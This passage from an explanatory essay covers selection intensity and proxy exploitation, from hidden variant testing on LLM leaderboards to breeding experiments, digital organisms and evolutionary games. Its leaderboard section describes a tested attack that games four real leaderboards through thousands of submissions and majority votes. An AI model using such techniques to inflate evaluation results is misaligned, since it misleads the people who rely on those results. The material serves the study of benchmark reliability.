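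This correction covers only features that somebody has thought to measure, so a flattering answer of ordinary length and format keeps its advantage. It also does not distinguish padding from useful detail. If longer answers are often better because they explain more, the correction removes some of the credit they deserve.

Nobody has published a test of selection intensity in which developers choose among different numbers of variants by Arena rating and people then measure how useful, accurate or varied the chosen models are. The Llama 4 case involved both many variants and deliberate optimisation for votes, so we cannot tell from it whether choosing among 27 variants did more harm than choosing among three would have.

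### When variants share their luck

On Arena, each variant gets different prompts and voters, so chance affects each score separately. On a fixed test, all variants answer the same questions, so they share some of their luck. If the test happens to contain many questions on a topic that the whole model family handles well, every variant scores too high. Choosing the highest-scoring variant then adds less further inflation than it would on Arena.

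To see how much less, suppose that k equally good variants have scores that correlate at ρ. Each score can be written as

score of variant v = average + σ·(√ρ·F + √(1−ρ)·ε_v)

where F is the luck that all the variants share, ε_v is the luck of variant v alone, and both follow a standard bell curve. F is the same for every variant, so it has no influence on which one wins. Only the individual part matters, and the expected gain from picking the best is

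√(1−ρ) · E_k · σ

where E_k is the expected maximum of k independent draws. For 27 variants, E_k is 2.00. A correlation of 0.46 reduces the gain to 1.47 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.92 reduces it to 0.57, about the same as choosing between two independent variants.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured those two correlations in the same family of models, five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model. The score was the average of MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

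The correlation between the five versions' scores depends on which sources of chance Yang and Chen included. They first asked how the scores would vary if the tests contained other questions of the same kind. GSM8K has only 1,319 questions, compared with 14,042 in MMLU, so its result is much less certain, and it accounts for 91% of the chance variation in the combined score. The correlation was 0.40 on GSM8K's questions and 0.46 for the combined score. When they also let the mix of MMLU's 57 subjects vary, the correlation rose to 0.92, because a different mix would raise or lower all five versions' scores together.

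Hidden selection matters a lot on this test when the luck comes from the choice of individual questions, although pooling all the questions gives a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that it hardly matters. The correlation also varies with the training method. Among larger models, versions trained to imitate example answers correlated at 0.52 to 0.58, while versions of a Qwen model trained on preferences between pairs of answers correlated at 0.81.

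Yang and Chen also calculated how many independent tries are equivalent to 27 correlated ones. They compared the lead a model needs over a rival for the difference to be statistically significant. The table shows their results beside the average luck from the formula above.

| Correlation between variants | Average luck from the best of 27 (standard deviations) | Independent tries with the same average luck | Independent tries with the same threshold for significance |
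|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 1.52 | about 10 | 19 |
| 0.56 | 1.33 | about 7 | 14 |
| 0.71 | 1.08 | about 4 | 9 |
| 0.86 | 0.75 | 2 to 3 | 5 |

By this measure, 27 tries act like 5 to 19 independent ones. These numbers are higher than those for average luck because a significance test is meant to rule out rare lucky results, and correlation between tries reduces those less than it reduces the average. The correlations are examples from public model families because nobody outside a company can measure how similar its private variants are.

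On Arena, Yang and Chen found correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for pairs of models from the same company, which is practically zero. The best of the 27 variants there would have gained the full 2.0 standard deviations from luck. A live leaderboard therefore adds more luck per variant than a fixed test with the same margin of error, but unlike a fixed test, it can correct the result with fresh votes.

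### An audit of 394 rankings

Yang and Chen then asked how many published rankings could survive hidden selection. They used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked downloadable models by their average score on six fixed tests. They took 394 cases from the leaderboard's first version where one organisation's model ranked directly above another's, and divided each lead by its standard error.

The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Only three of the 394 leads exceeded 1.64 standard errors, the threshold for significance at the 5% level without any correction for selection. The other 391 were not significant even if nobody had tested any variant in private.

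If a model is the best of 27 private variants that correlate at 0.56, the threshold for a significant lead rises to 2.68 standard errors. The first- and third-place leads were then no longer significant. The first-place lead was 2.61 standard errors, and after allowing for further uncertainty in their estimates, Yang and Chen found that it would remain significant with 27 hidden variants only if those variants correlated at 0.85 or more. The method could not assess the second-place lead because the two models were too similar, but a cruder, more cautious correction still supported it. On the second version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors survived every correction shown for it.

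For most neighbouring pairs, ordinary chance already makes the order uncertain, so hidden selection is a secondary problem. These results do not show that the models were equally good or that anyone had tested variants in secret. Neighbours on a list of nearly 400 models are bound to have similar scores, and models far apart on the list may still differ reliably. The figure of 27 comes from Arena, but 3.2% of the organisations on the Open LLM Leaderboard had publicly submitted at least that many models, so such numbers are plausible there too.

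### What happened when researchers rebuilt old tests

For years, machine learning researchers competed intensely on the same public test sets and used them to help choose their models. Theory suggested that the resulting scores would not hold up on new data. To check, researchers built new tests as similar as possible to two famous ones, the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises results in which accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on a new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14% on a new ImageNet test set, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. That would be unlikely if the better models had succeeded mainly by exploiting quirks of the old test sets. The drop seems to come mostly from differences between the old and new photographs.

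A study of more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, reached a similar conclusion. Contestants see their scores on one set of data during a competition, and the organisers determine the final ranking on another. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explains that this allowed a direct comparison of the two rankings. The study found little sign of severe overfitting, meaning success on the visible data that fails to carry over to the other set.

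Fregonara and colleagues went further and deliberately selected models on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks, two with images or simple signals and three with language. In each run, they trained 30 models with different settings, then picked one by its score on separate validation data, as textbooks recommend, and one by its score on the test set.

Selecting models on the test set raised the reported scores on all five tasks, but the effect was often small compared with other sources of random variation, such as how the data was split. In many cases both methods picked the same model. When the researchers selected every model on the test set, the rankings hardly changed, because all the scores rose by similar amounts.

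This reassurance from Fregonara and colleagues depends on everyone selecting in the same way, and their language models were small, with at most 142 million parameters. The researchers call it unfair to compare a model selected on the test with one selected on validation data. They cite a 2026 study in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test reached the top ranks of several leaderboards for predicting drug properties. Hidden selection on Arena resembles that unequal case. If every company published the best of 27 equally good variants, all of them would gain about 13 points and the ranking would suffer little. If only one company did so, only its score would rise.

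### Why fixed tests hold up better than theory predicts

The pessimistic theory concerns the worst case, in which developers use every score to learn about the hidden test questions and design their next model around what they learn. To keep scores accurate over k submissions, the number of test questions may then need to grow with √k. If developers do not adapt their models to earlier scores, growth with log k is enough. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 could therefore require about ten times as many questions in the worst case, but only about twice as many without adaptation.

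One explanation for the good results is that developers ignore most of what they could learn from a leaderboard. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes an argument by Blum and Hardt about the Ladder, a leaderboard that changes its published score only when a submission clearly beats the record. Developers then learn almost nothing about the test from most submissions, and the required number of questions again grows only with log k. Researchers who react mainly to convincing new records behave as if they were using the Ladder, even if the real leaderboard publishes every score.

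Selection intensity also grows slowly with the number of models compared, which limits the effect of luck. On a test with 10,000 questions, the standard error of a model's accuracy is at most half a percentage point. Choosing the best of 27 equally good models then inflates the winner's score by at most about 1 point on average, and choosing the best of a million inflates it by at most 2.6. When real differences between models are larger than this, luck has little effect on their order.

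That calculation assumes a fixed set of candidates, but a related argument covers models that developers design after seeing earlier scores. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* proposes measuring how much information it takes to explain a model to an expert in the field who has learned nothing from the test. If 20 yes-or-no choices are enough, the model is one of about a million possibilities, and the limit of 2.6 points applies. A model that had memorised the quirks of thousands of questions would need a far longer description. The paper also notes that tests with many possible answers per question are harder to exploit than tests with two.

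Modern language model leaderboards may be less well protected. They often report separate scores for many tasks, so a model that sets no overall record can still be the best at mathematics, or at some mixture of mathematics and translation. Each of these smaller records gives developers more information about the test. Allouah and Duchi proved that the number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and that the √k worst case returns once there are about log k criteria.

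An attack was also tested on data from four real leaderboards. The attacker submitted thousands of combined systems, each of which sent each prompt to one of two existing language models, picked at random. The attacker then took a majority vote among the systems the leaderboard reported as good to decide which model a final system should use for each prompt. The vote gave the final system information about the test but no new ability.

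| Leaderboard | False wins when it reports only new overall records | False wins when it reports results by task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 61.2% | 100% |

A false win is when the attacker comes first on the questions it attacked but not on held-out questions. Reporting by task made the attack more successful on all four leaderboards, even though the attacker saw only systems that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. Reporting only overall records gave good protection on HELM Lite but not on the other three.

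The attacker needed 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and made 32,768 on each of the others, far more than the 27 variants Meta tested. The attacker also set out to exploit the test, which most developers do not. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development comes close to such an attack. Older tests, which have a good record, mostly ranked models by a single number. Allouah and Duchi's results mean that this record is not strong evidence that rankings with many separate scores will hold up as well.

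## Animal breeding and digital organisms

Animal breeders have long faced the conflict between quick and lasting gains that hampers population-based training. They have also run an experiment that is rare in machine learning, in which they varied the share of animals kept as parents while measuring the same trait on the same number of animals in every generation.

### Robertson's theory of limits

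In 1960 the geneticist Alan Robertson asked how far selection can move a population before useful variation runs out. *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* (Roberts, 1966) summarises his answer. The first generation gains h²·i·σ, as in the breeder's equation, but later gains shrink because a small group of parents loses gene variants by chance. An animal carries two copies of each gene and passes on one at random, so a useful variant that only one or two parents carry can vanish even though the breeder is selecting for it.

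The size of the loss follows from a short argument. N parents carry 2N copies of a gene, and two copies picked at random in the next generation descend from the same parental copy with probability 1/2N. Genetic variation therefore shrinks by a fraction 1/2N per generation, and so does the gain. Adding up all the gains gives

total gain = h²iσ·[1 + (1 − 1/2N) + (1 − 1/2N)² + …] = 2N·h²iσ

Half of this total arrives within about 1.4N generations.

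Now suppose a breeder measures T animals per generation and keeps a share p. Then N = pT, and the selection intensity is φ(z)/p, so

N·i = pT · φ(z)/p = T·φ(z)

The total gain is proportional to the height of the bell curve at the cut-off score z. The curve is highest in the middle, so the breeder gains most in the long run by keeping half the animals. A stricter cut-off raises i but reduces N by a larger factor.

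The table applies this to 200 measured animals. Gains are in units of h²σ.

| Share kept | Parents | Gain after 1 generation | After 25 | After 100 | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 2.1 | 29.8 | 41.0 | 41 |
| 10% | 20 | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.6 | 70 |
| 20% | 40 | 1.4 | 30.2 | 80.2 | 112 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 62.9 | 160 |
| 80% | 160 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 30.1 | 112 |

Keeping half the animals as parents is best only over a very long time. In 1970, Robertson extended the theory to fixed periods and found that the best share to keep depends on the number of generations divided by the number of animals measured. Selection should therefore be much stronger in large populations. With 200,000 animals and 25 generations, the same formula gives a best share of about one in 2,000, because even that leaves about 100 parents.

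The theory assumes many unlinked genes, each with a small effect that adds to the others. It leaves out new mutations and any natural selection against the trait the breeder wants. It also assumes selection on each gene is weak enough for chance to matter. If a few genes have large effects, even a fairly small population will usually keep their useful variants.

### Beetles, flies and maize

The cleanest test used flour beetles. In *The effect of different selection intensities on selection response in egg-laying*, Ruano, Orozco and López-Fanjul (1975) counted the eggs that about 200 females per line laid over four days. They bred from the best 5, 10, 20, 33 or 50% of females and an equal number of randomly chosen males. Each selection intensity had two separate lines, which started at an average of 19 eggs and were selected for 32 generations.

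| Share of females kept | Eggs gained per generation, first 16 | Eggs gained per generation, last 16 | Total gain | Inbreeding at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.07 | 1.31 | 86 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 4.13 | 1.14 | 84 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 3.43 | 2.07 | 88 | 0.23 |
| 33% | 3.16 | 1.87 | 80 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1.66 | 1.71 | 54 | 0.06 |

The inbreeding coefficient is the probability that an animal's two copies of a gene descend from the same ancestral copy, so it measures narrowing directly. The four steeper treatments did not differ in final egg-laying by a statistically reliable amount, but inbreeding was five times as high in the lines that kept 5% as in those that kept 33%. All the lines were selected on the same score for the same number of rounds and measured at the same time. This is strong evidence that steep selection can narrow a population more than gentler selection that makes the same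 progress.

Robertson's theory predicted that keeping between 10 and 20% would be best over 32 generations, and the lines that kept 20% finished first by a small margin. The lines that kept half were still far behind at that point, although they were improving as fast as ever, so the results are not evidence that weaker selection is always better.

Strong selection also had a harmful effect that the egg count did not measure. In the most strongly selected lines, more of the chosen beetles died or failed to reproduce. Ruano and colleagues attribute this to inbreeding.

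*Effect of selection intensity and population size on percent oil in maize* (Silvela, Rodgers and colleagues, 1989) reports similar harm over ten cycles of selection for oily kernels. Keeping 5% raised the oil content more than keeping 17%, but the plants lost more vigour. In both experiments, the proxy score accurately measured its trait, and the harm was to health and fertility, which the breeder did not score.

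In *The effects of population size and selection intensity*, Jones, Frankham and Barker (1968) selected fruit flies for the number of bristles on the abdomen over 50 generations, keeping 10, 20 or 40% of those measured. They report that, for the same number of flies measured, gentler selection gave a larger response, but the share kept mattered much less than the number measured. Much of the response seemed to come from a few genes with large effects, contrary to the theory's assumption.

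Frankham (1977) later compared the rankings of the same lines with Robertson's predictions for fixed periods in *Optimum selection intensities in artificial selection programmes*. The predictions were right in six of the seven comparisons where the number of generations was small relative to the number of flies, and wrong in all five of the others. After 50 generations, with 200 flies measured per generation, the lines that kept 10% were ahead of those that kept 40%, and those that kept 20% came last, although the theory had predicted they would come first.

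Frankham thinks the most likely reason for the mismatch is that selection reduces the effective number of parents, which determines how quickly gene variants are lost by chance. Good genes run in families, so the selected parents are often related. He estimates that the effective number is about 45% of the actual number when a breeder keeps 10% of the animals, and 79% when the breeder keeps 40%. But this should have hurt the 10% lines most, and they did well. Chance may explain part of the mismatch, since lines under the same treatment varied widely.

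*Impact of selection on effective population size* (2007) recounts that some breeders, to avoid selecting too many relatives, limited how many offspring of an extreme individual they selected. This keeps more families in the population while still allowing selection within each family.

### When steep selection costs little

In the beetle experiment, keeping a smaller share of the 200 females made selection steeper but also left fewer mothers. Jones and colleagues separated these two effects by holding the number of parents constant and measuring more flies. Steeper selection then increased both the speed of the response and its total. Much of the harm from steep selection in Robertson's theory therefore comes from having few parents, and a breeder who measures more animals can select steeply without reducing the number of parents.

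Chance loss was not always the reason progress stopped, either. Roberts examined seven lines of mice that breeders had selected for high or low weight until the lines stopped responding. Half the response occurred within 0.2N to 0.6N generations, much sooner than the 1.4N that theory predicts when chance loss sets the limit. He concluded that selection should already have fixed the useful variants, or that something other than chance loss had halted the response. If he was right, keeping more parents would have gained little.

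Even small populations can respond to selection for many generations if they start with enough variation. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment* describes mice bred for longer shin bones from only 14 to 16 pairs per generation. Average shin length was still increasing steadily at generation 17, and the predicted limit was around generation 90. *Genomic characterization of the world’s longest selection experiment in mouse* describes another experiment, in which more than 140 generations of selection almost tripled body weight relative to an unselected line. Neither experiment compared different selection intensities, but both show that a theoretical limit may be too distant to matter in practice.

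New mutations can restart a response to selection after the original variation is gone. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* reports an experiment on worms so inbred that they started with almost no genetic variation. Over 48 generations, selection for small bodies worked quickly, but selection for large ones did not. New mutations therefore do not guarantee progress in the direction the breeder wants.

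Robertson's rule still holds in the very long run when mutation is included. If mutation adds an amount V of genetic variation per generation and chance removes a fraction 1/2N, the variation settles at 2N·V. The steady response is then proportional to N·i, which is again largest when the breeder keeps half. But mutation allows a population that has become too uniform under intense selection to recover if the breeder later keeps more parents, whereas without mutation a lost variant is lost permanently.

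### Muir's hens

Egg producers often keep several hens in one cage, where the birds may peck each other to death. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs can make this worse. Suppose twelve hens in a cage would each lay 100 eggs if all were peaceful, but one is aggressive. She drives the others from the food, so she lays 10 more eggs and each of her eleven cage-mates lays 5 fewer. The breeder selects her because she lays the most, even though the cage's total falls by 45. If all twelve hens in a later cage inherit her behaviour, each gains 10 eggs but loses 55, and average output falls to 55.

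The aggressive hen's egg count is accurate, but it is a bad score for breeding because it includes eggs she gained at other hens' expense and leaves out the eggs they lost. The score can therefore be exploited without any measurement error in the ordinary sense.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, that scored cages instead of individual hens. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected the whole family based on how the group did. Under this scoring, a peaceful cage in the example above would beat the aggressive hen's cage by 45 eggs.

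| Measure, per year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in group cages | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, the death rate in the group cages was about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Muir infers that farmers might no longer need to trim these birds' beaks, which is commonly done to limit injuries from pecking.

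Better survival explains most of the extra eggs. At the original laying rate, hens that lived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs each, roughly twice as many as before. The rest came from a higher laying rate, so selecting for the group's output did not make individual hens less productive.

Muir's result probably depended on housing relatives together as well as on scoring hens by group. If aggressive and peaceful hens are mixed at random, most cages contain some of each, and the cages' totals differ little. When a cage holds sisters and half-sisters, an aggressive family suffers from its own behaviour, so the totals vary more from cage to cage.

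One weakness of this comparison is that the unselected hens lived alone, so we can't tell from them how deaths in group cages would have changed over the same years without selection, such as through better care. Craig and Muir (1996) addressed this in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, a separate study of behaviour after seven generations, in which they housed selected, unselected and commercial hens both alone and in cages of twelve.

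Muir changed the unit being scored, and with it the error in the score. He did not vary the steepness of selection, the number of rounds or the timing of measurement. The experiment therefore supports the view that a bad score causes exploitation, but provides little evidence about the effect of steepness. Harder selection would probably spread aggression faster if applied to individual layers, and peaceful behaviour faster if applied to whole cages.

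### Survival of the flattest

Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each point is a possible set of genes and its height is the rate of reproduction. An organism on a high, narrow peak reproduces fast, but almost any mutation harms its offspring. An organism on a lower, broader peak reproduces more slowly, but its offspring tolerate most mutations.

Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, give a simple rule for which peak wins. Let w be the speed at which a strain copies itself, μ the average number of mutations per copy, and a the share of mutations that are fatal. A fraction e^(−aμ) of the copies then survives, and the strain grows at the rate

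w·e^(−aμ)

The fast strain A beats the robust strain B as long as μ is below

μ* = log(w_A/w_B) / (a_A − a_B)

Suppose organism A copies itself 10% faster than organism B, but 40% of A's mutations are fatal, compared with 20% of B's. Selection favours A, on the high, narrow fitness peak, when there are fewer than 0.48 mutations per copy, and B, on the lower, broader peak, when there are more.

Wilke and colleagues tested the idea in 2001 with digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. They evolved each of 40 ancestors for 1,000 generations twice, once at a low mutation rate and once at a rate four times higher. From the resulting pairs of strains, they picked the twelve whose copying speeds differed most. In all twelve, the strain from the low mutation rate copied itself at least 1.5 times as fast as its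 counterpart, and in two pairs it was more than ten times as fast.

The researchers then had the two strains in each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster strain won at low rates, and the slower one drove it to extinction at high rates. These pairs had the largest gaps in speed, so they were a demanding test for the slower strains. Wilke and Adami suggest that the robust programs, which had not simply added unused code, had become more redundant and lost some highly optimised functions.

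In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the competitions and confirmed the result under the original conditions. When they also varied the organisms' starting priorities at random, one pair no longer showed a clear pattern. In the other eleven, the average threshold rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per copy. RNA viruses mutate unusually often, but most estimates of their mutation rates are about 1 per copy or lower. The effect may therefore be rarer in nature than the original experiment suggested, although mutation rates in programs and viruses may not be comparable.

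An appendix to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) treats peaks with smooth slopes, where a mutation can be slightly harmful instead of fatal. In this biological model, a population's growth rate is the height of its peak times a penalty for narrowness. For a bell-shaped peak of width s, the growth rate works out as

height × [s²/(s² + v)]^(d/2)

where d is the number of traits that mutate and v is the variance of each trait in the population after mutation. Suppose one peak is three times as wide as another, and the typical mutation is half the width of the narrow one. With a single trait, the broad peak wins if it is at least 85% as high. With ten traits, 19% is enough, because the penalty multiplies across traits.

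A higher mutation rate does not always favor broad fitness peaks. *Robustness and epistasis in mutation-selection models* (2009) examines a model with a high, narrow peak and a low, broad one at opposite ends of the space of possible gene sequences. When the sequences are long enough, a rising mutation rate scatters the population before the low peak gains the advantage, so hardly any organisms ever occupy the broad peak.

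Selection still favours fit organisms when mutation rates are high. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* argues that robustness is a component of fitness, just as copying speed is. A strain's speed over one generation poorly predicts its growth over many, because it leaves out what happens to mutated descendants. A breeder who ranked the programs by speed alone would have picked the eventual losers in every high-mutation contest.

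The 2001 experiment varied the mutation rate, but not the steepness of selection, the number of rounds, the time at which fitness counted, or the error in a score. The simple rule suggests that steeper selection would raise the threshold. If selection squared every ratio of speeds, so that A's advantage grew from 1.10 to 1.21, and fatal mutations stayed fatal, the threshold would double to 0.95 mutations per copy. At mutation rates between 0.48 and 0.95, the narrow peak would then win only because selection was steeper.

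## Cooperation and exploitation in evolutionary games

An aggressive hen lays more eggs by making her cage-mates lay fewer. Evolutionary game theory studies such conflicts in simple models, where a player's payoff depends on the strategies of others and strategies with high payoffs spread. Researchers can vary the strength of selection in these models without changing anything else.

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a version called the donation game, a cooperator gives up an amount C so that the other player gains a larger amount B. With B = 3 and C = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 3, and the cooperator loses 1. A player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

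### Copying more successful players

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, analyzed a population of N players who sometimes imitate each other. At each step, one random player compares payoffs with another and copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[σ(own payoff − other's payoff)])

Here σ is the strength of selection. If the other player earns 1 more, the probability of copying them is 50.2% under weak selection (σ = 0.01), which is close to chance, and 99.995% under strong selection (σ = 10).

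The rule has the same form as soft best-of-n with two candidates. Game theorists call σ the intensity of selection, but it measures how sharply the rule favors the higher payoff, not the resulting gain. If payoffs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one comparison raises the average payoff by 0.005 standard deviations at σ = 0.01 and by 0.56 at σ = 10. However large σ becomes, comparing two players cannot select more strongly than best-of-2.

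Whether selection counts as weak depends on N times σ, because a new strategy has to spread from one player to all N, and a small bias at each step compounds. Suppose a strategy always earns 1 more than its rival and σ is 0.01. In a population of 10, selection is weak, since a single player with this strategy has a 10.5% chance of eventually being copied by everyone, compared with 10% by luck alone. With the same σ, selection is strong in a population of 1,000, where the chance is 1%, ten times the 0.1% expected by luck.

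Traulsen and colleagues applied their formula to a prisoner's dilemma with 20 players, where a defector's total payoff is always 21 points higher than a cooperator's. If half the players cooperate at the start, the probability that cooperation takes over is 11% at a selection intensity of σ = 0.01 and less than one in a billion at σ = 0.1. Weaker selection reduces the effect of the defectors' advantage, but it never changes which strategy has the better odds.

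### The one-third rule

In other games, the strength of selection can change which strategy selection favours. Suppose pairs play three rounds of the donation game, and each player either always defects or plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 6 each. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the defector earns 3. Two defectors earn nothing.

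Tit-for-tat does better than defection only when more than a quarter of the population plays it. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors is at a disadvantage, and strong selection removes it. Under weak selection, chance sometimes raises the strategy's share above that threshold, after which its advantage grows.

The one-third rule applies to large populations under weak selection. A neutral strategy that starts with one player in a population of N has a 1/N chance of taking over. A new strategy has a better chance than that if the share of players it needs to gain the higher payoff is below one third. The third comes from averaging over the course of an invasion. When a share x of players has the new strategy, the payoff difference counts with weight 1 − x, because many invasions die out before reaching high values of x. The average of x with these weights is one third.

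The table applies the copying rule to this game with 100 players.

| σ | N × σ | Chance that one tit-for-tat player takes over from defectors | Chance that one defector takes over from tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.1% | 0.43% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.68% | 0.00006% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.00001% | practically 0 |

Weak selection helps tit-for-tat, but stronger selection stops it from becoming established. Strong selection is even more effective at protecting a tit-for-tat population that is already established, so over an extremely long period the population would still cooperate most of the time. But cooperation would take very long to become established, because at σ = 1 about ten million tit-for-tat players would have to appear, one at a time, before one of them succeeded.

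Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, proved that the one-third rule depends on the order of its two limits. The rule holds if selection becomes weak before the population becomes large, which keeps the product of population size N and selection intensity σ small. In the opposite order, a new strategy must do better when it is rare, which tit-for-tat does not. The order does not affect which of two strategies is more likely to replace the other.

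### When intermediate selection works best

In several models, cooperation does best under intermediate selection. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated up to 100,000 players whose strategies depended on the last one or two rounds with the same partner. In each generation, a player either adopted a random new strategy or compared itself with another player under the copying rule. Nowak made cooperation unusually hard by setting its cost at 95% or 99% of the benefit.

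Cooperation was highest when σ was between about 10 and 5,000. With 1,000 players and σ = 100, the population cooperated nearly all the time if 0.5 to 5% of players tried a random strategy in each generation. At σ = 10,000, this range of mutation rates was narrower. Defection lasts until mutation produces enough reciprocating players to support each other, and Nowak concludes that a population needs some randomness to escape it. Cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift towards forgiving too much, and a varied population slows that drift.

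These results are evidence against extreme selection, but not evidence for gentle selection. When cooperation costs 95% of the benefit, two cooperators gain only 0.05 each per round. A player who sees another earning 0.05 more per game copies that player's strategy 62% of the time at σ = 10 and 99.3% of the time at σ = 100. Selection this strong still worked well if the population was large and mutation kept supplying new strategies.

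*Evolution of cooperation with joint liability* (2021) describes a different mechanism in a model of borrowers who cooperate, defect, or punish defectors. Strong selection drives the punishers to extinction, and defectors can then take over. Under intermediate selection, punishers can eliminate the defectors first. An intermediate population size was also best in this model, whereas larger populations always did at least slightly better in Nowak's.

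The time between rounds of selection also matters. *The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation* reports that, in a prisoner's dilemma with 100 players, defection becomes more likely when players play fewer games before selection. When a cooperator meets a defector in that game, the cooperator earns nothing and the defector earns 1.2. A score based on one such meeting puts the defector ahead by 1.2, but if half the population cooperates, the defectors' long-run average is only 0.15 higher (0.65 versus 0.5). Scoring players after only a few games can therefore make selection effectively stronger as well as earlier.

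### Fairness in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount, but in experiments people often reject low offers.

In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), Rand, Tarnita and colleagues simulated 100 players, each with an offer p and a minimum demand q. Every pair plays in both roles. One player then dies at random, and another reproduces with a probability proportional to exp(w × average payoff), where w is the strength of selection. This is soft best-of-n with the whole population as candidates, so it can favor high payoffs much more strongly than a comparison between two players.

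Under strong selection, offers and demands fell towards zero. When selection was weaker, the most common strategy was to offer a substantial amount and demand somewhat less. For some combinations of selection and mutation, the average offer and demand matched those in experiments, where people typically offer 30 to 50% and demand 20 to 35%.

Rejecting a low offer can be advantageous because the proposer loses more than the responder. Suppose players split 100 in each game, and a fair player offers and demands at least 40%, while an unfair player offers and demands at least 30%. The two types play each other twice, with each proposing once. The unfair player accepts the fair offer, so the fair player gets 60 and the unfair player gets 40. The fair player rejects the unfair offer, so both get nothing from that game. Two players of the same type always reach agreement and earn 100 each over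 two games. In a population of only these two types, fair players therefore earn more on average once they make up more than 40% of the population, while unfair players need to make up more than 60%.

In the ultimatum game, strong selection lowers offers in small steps. If everyone offers 40% and demands at least 40%, a player who would accept less earns just as much as the others, because nobody offers less. Once such players become common, players who offer less earn more, and strong selection reliably spreads their strategy.

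When selection is very weak and mutation is rare, the most favoured strategy offers one third and demands one third. More mutation raises the offer and lowers the demand, because players then face many strategies at once. With an average of five mutants per generation, the predicted offer is 43% and the predicted demand is 14%.

Rand and colleagues also had 140 people play a game online for 40 cents. Participants who said it was less clear which people around them were successful made higher offers and demands. The researchers treat unclear success as a sign of weak selection, but the result is only a correlation between behaviour in the game and one answer on a five-point scale.

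Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that the simulated fairness comes mainly from how mutation works. A mutant's offer and demand are random numbers between 0 and 1, so they average one half. Selection pulls both towards zero and mutation pushes them back up. Weakening selection can therefore produce any average between zero and one half, including the values seen in experiments.

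When Akdeniz and van Veelen limited each mutation to a change of at most 0.1, offers and demands stayed low unless selection was much weaker. Such weak selection produced other mismatches with the data. Players within a population were too similar, populations differed too much from one another, and average offers hardly depended on average demands.

Rand and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that the most common strategy was fair, as well as the average, and that their own simulations with small mutations gave similar results. But a player who makes fair offers and accepts everything never earns less than one who makes the same offers and rejects low ones. Rejecting low offers succeeds only when players who make fair offers and accept everything are absent or rare. Both sides agree that weaker selection makes average behaviour fairer, but the simulations are weak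 evidence that selection itself produced the fairness people show.

### How extortion works

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) gives formulas for such strategies in the donation game. One such strategy, called extortion, makes the player's payoff a fixed multiple of the partner's.

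With B = 3 and C = 1, one extortion strategy cooperates 60% of the time after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a share y of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.6y. The long-run payoffs per round are then

extortioner: 3y − 0.6y = 2.4y

partner: 3 × 0.6y − y = 0.8y

The extortioner always earns three times as much as its partner. The partner does best by always cooperating, which gives it 0.8 and the extortioner 2.4, more than the 2 each player earns from mutual cooperation. But when two extortioners meet, each cooperates only 60% as often as the other, so cooperation dies out and both earn nothing.

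A generous strategy never earns more than its partner. One example always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates 20% of the time after its partner defects. The table shows what the player in each row earns per round against the player in each column.

| Player | Against extortioner | Against unconditional cooperator | Against generous player | Against defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
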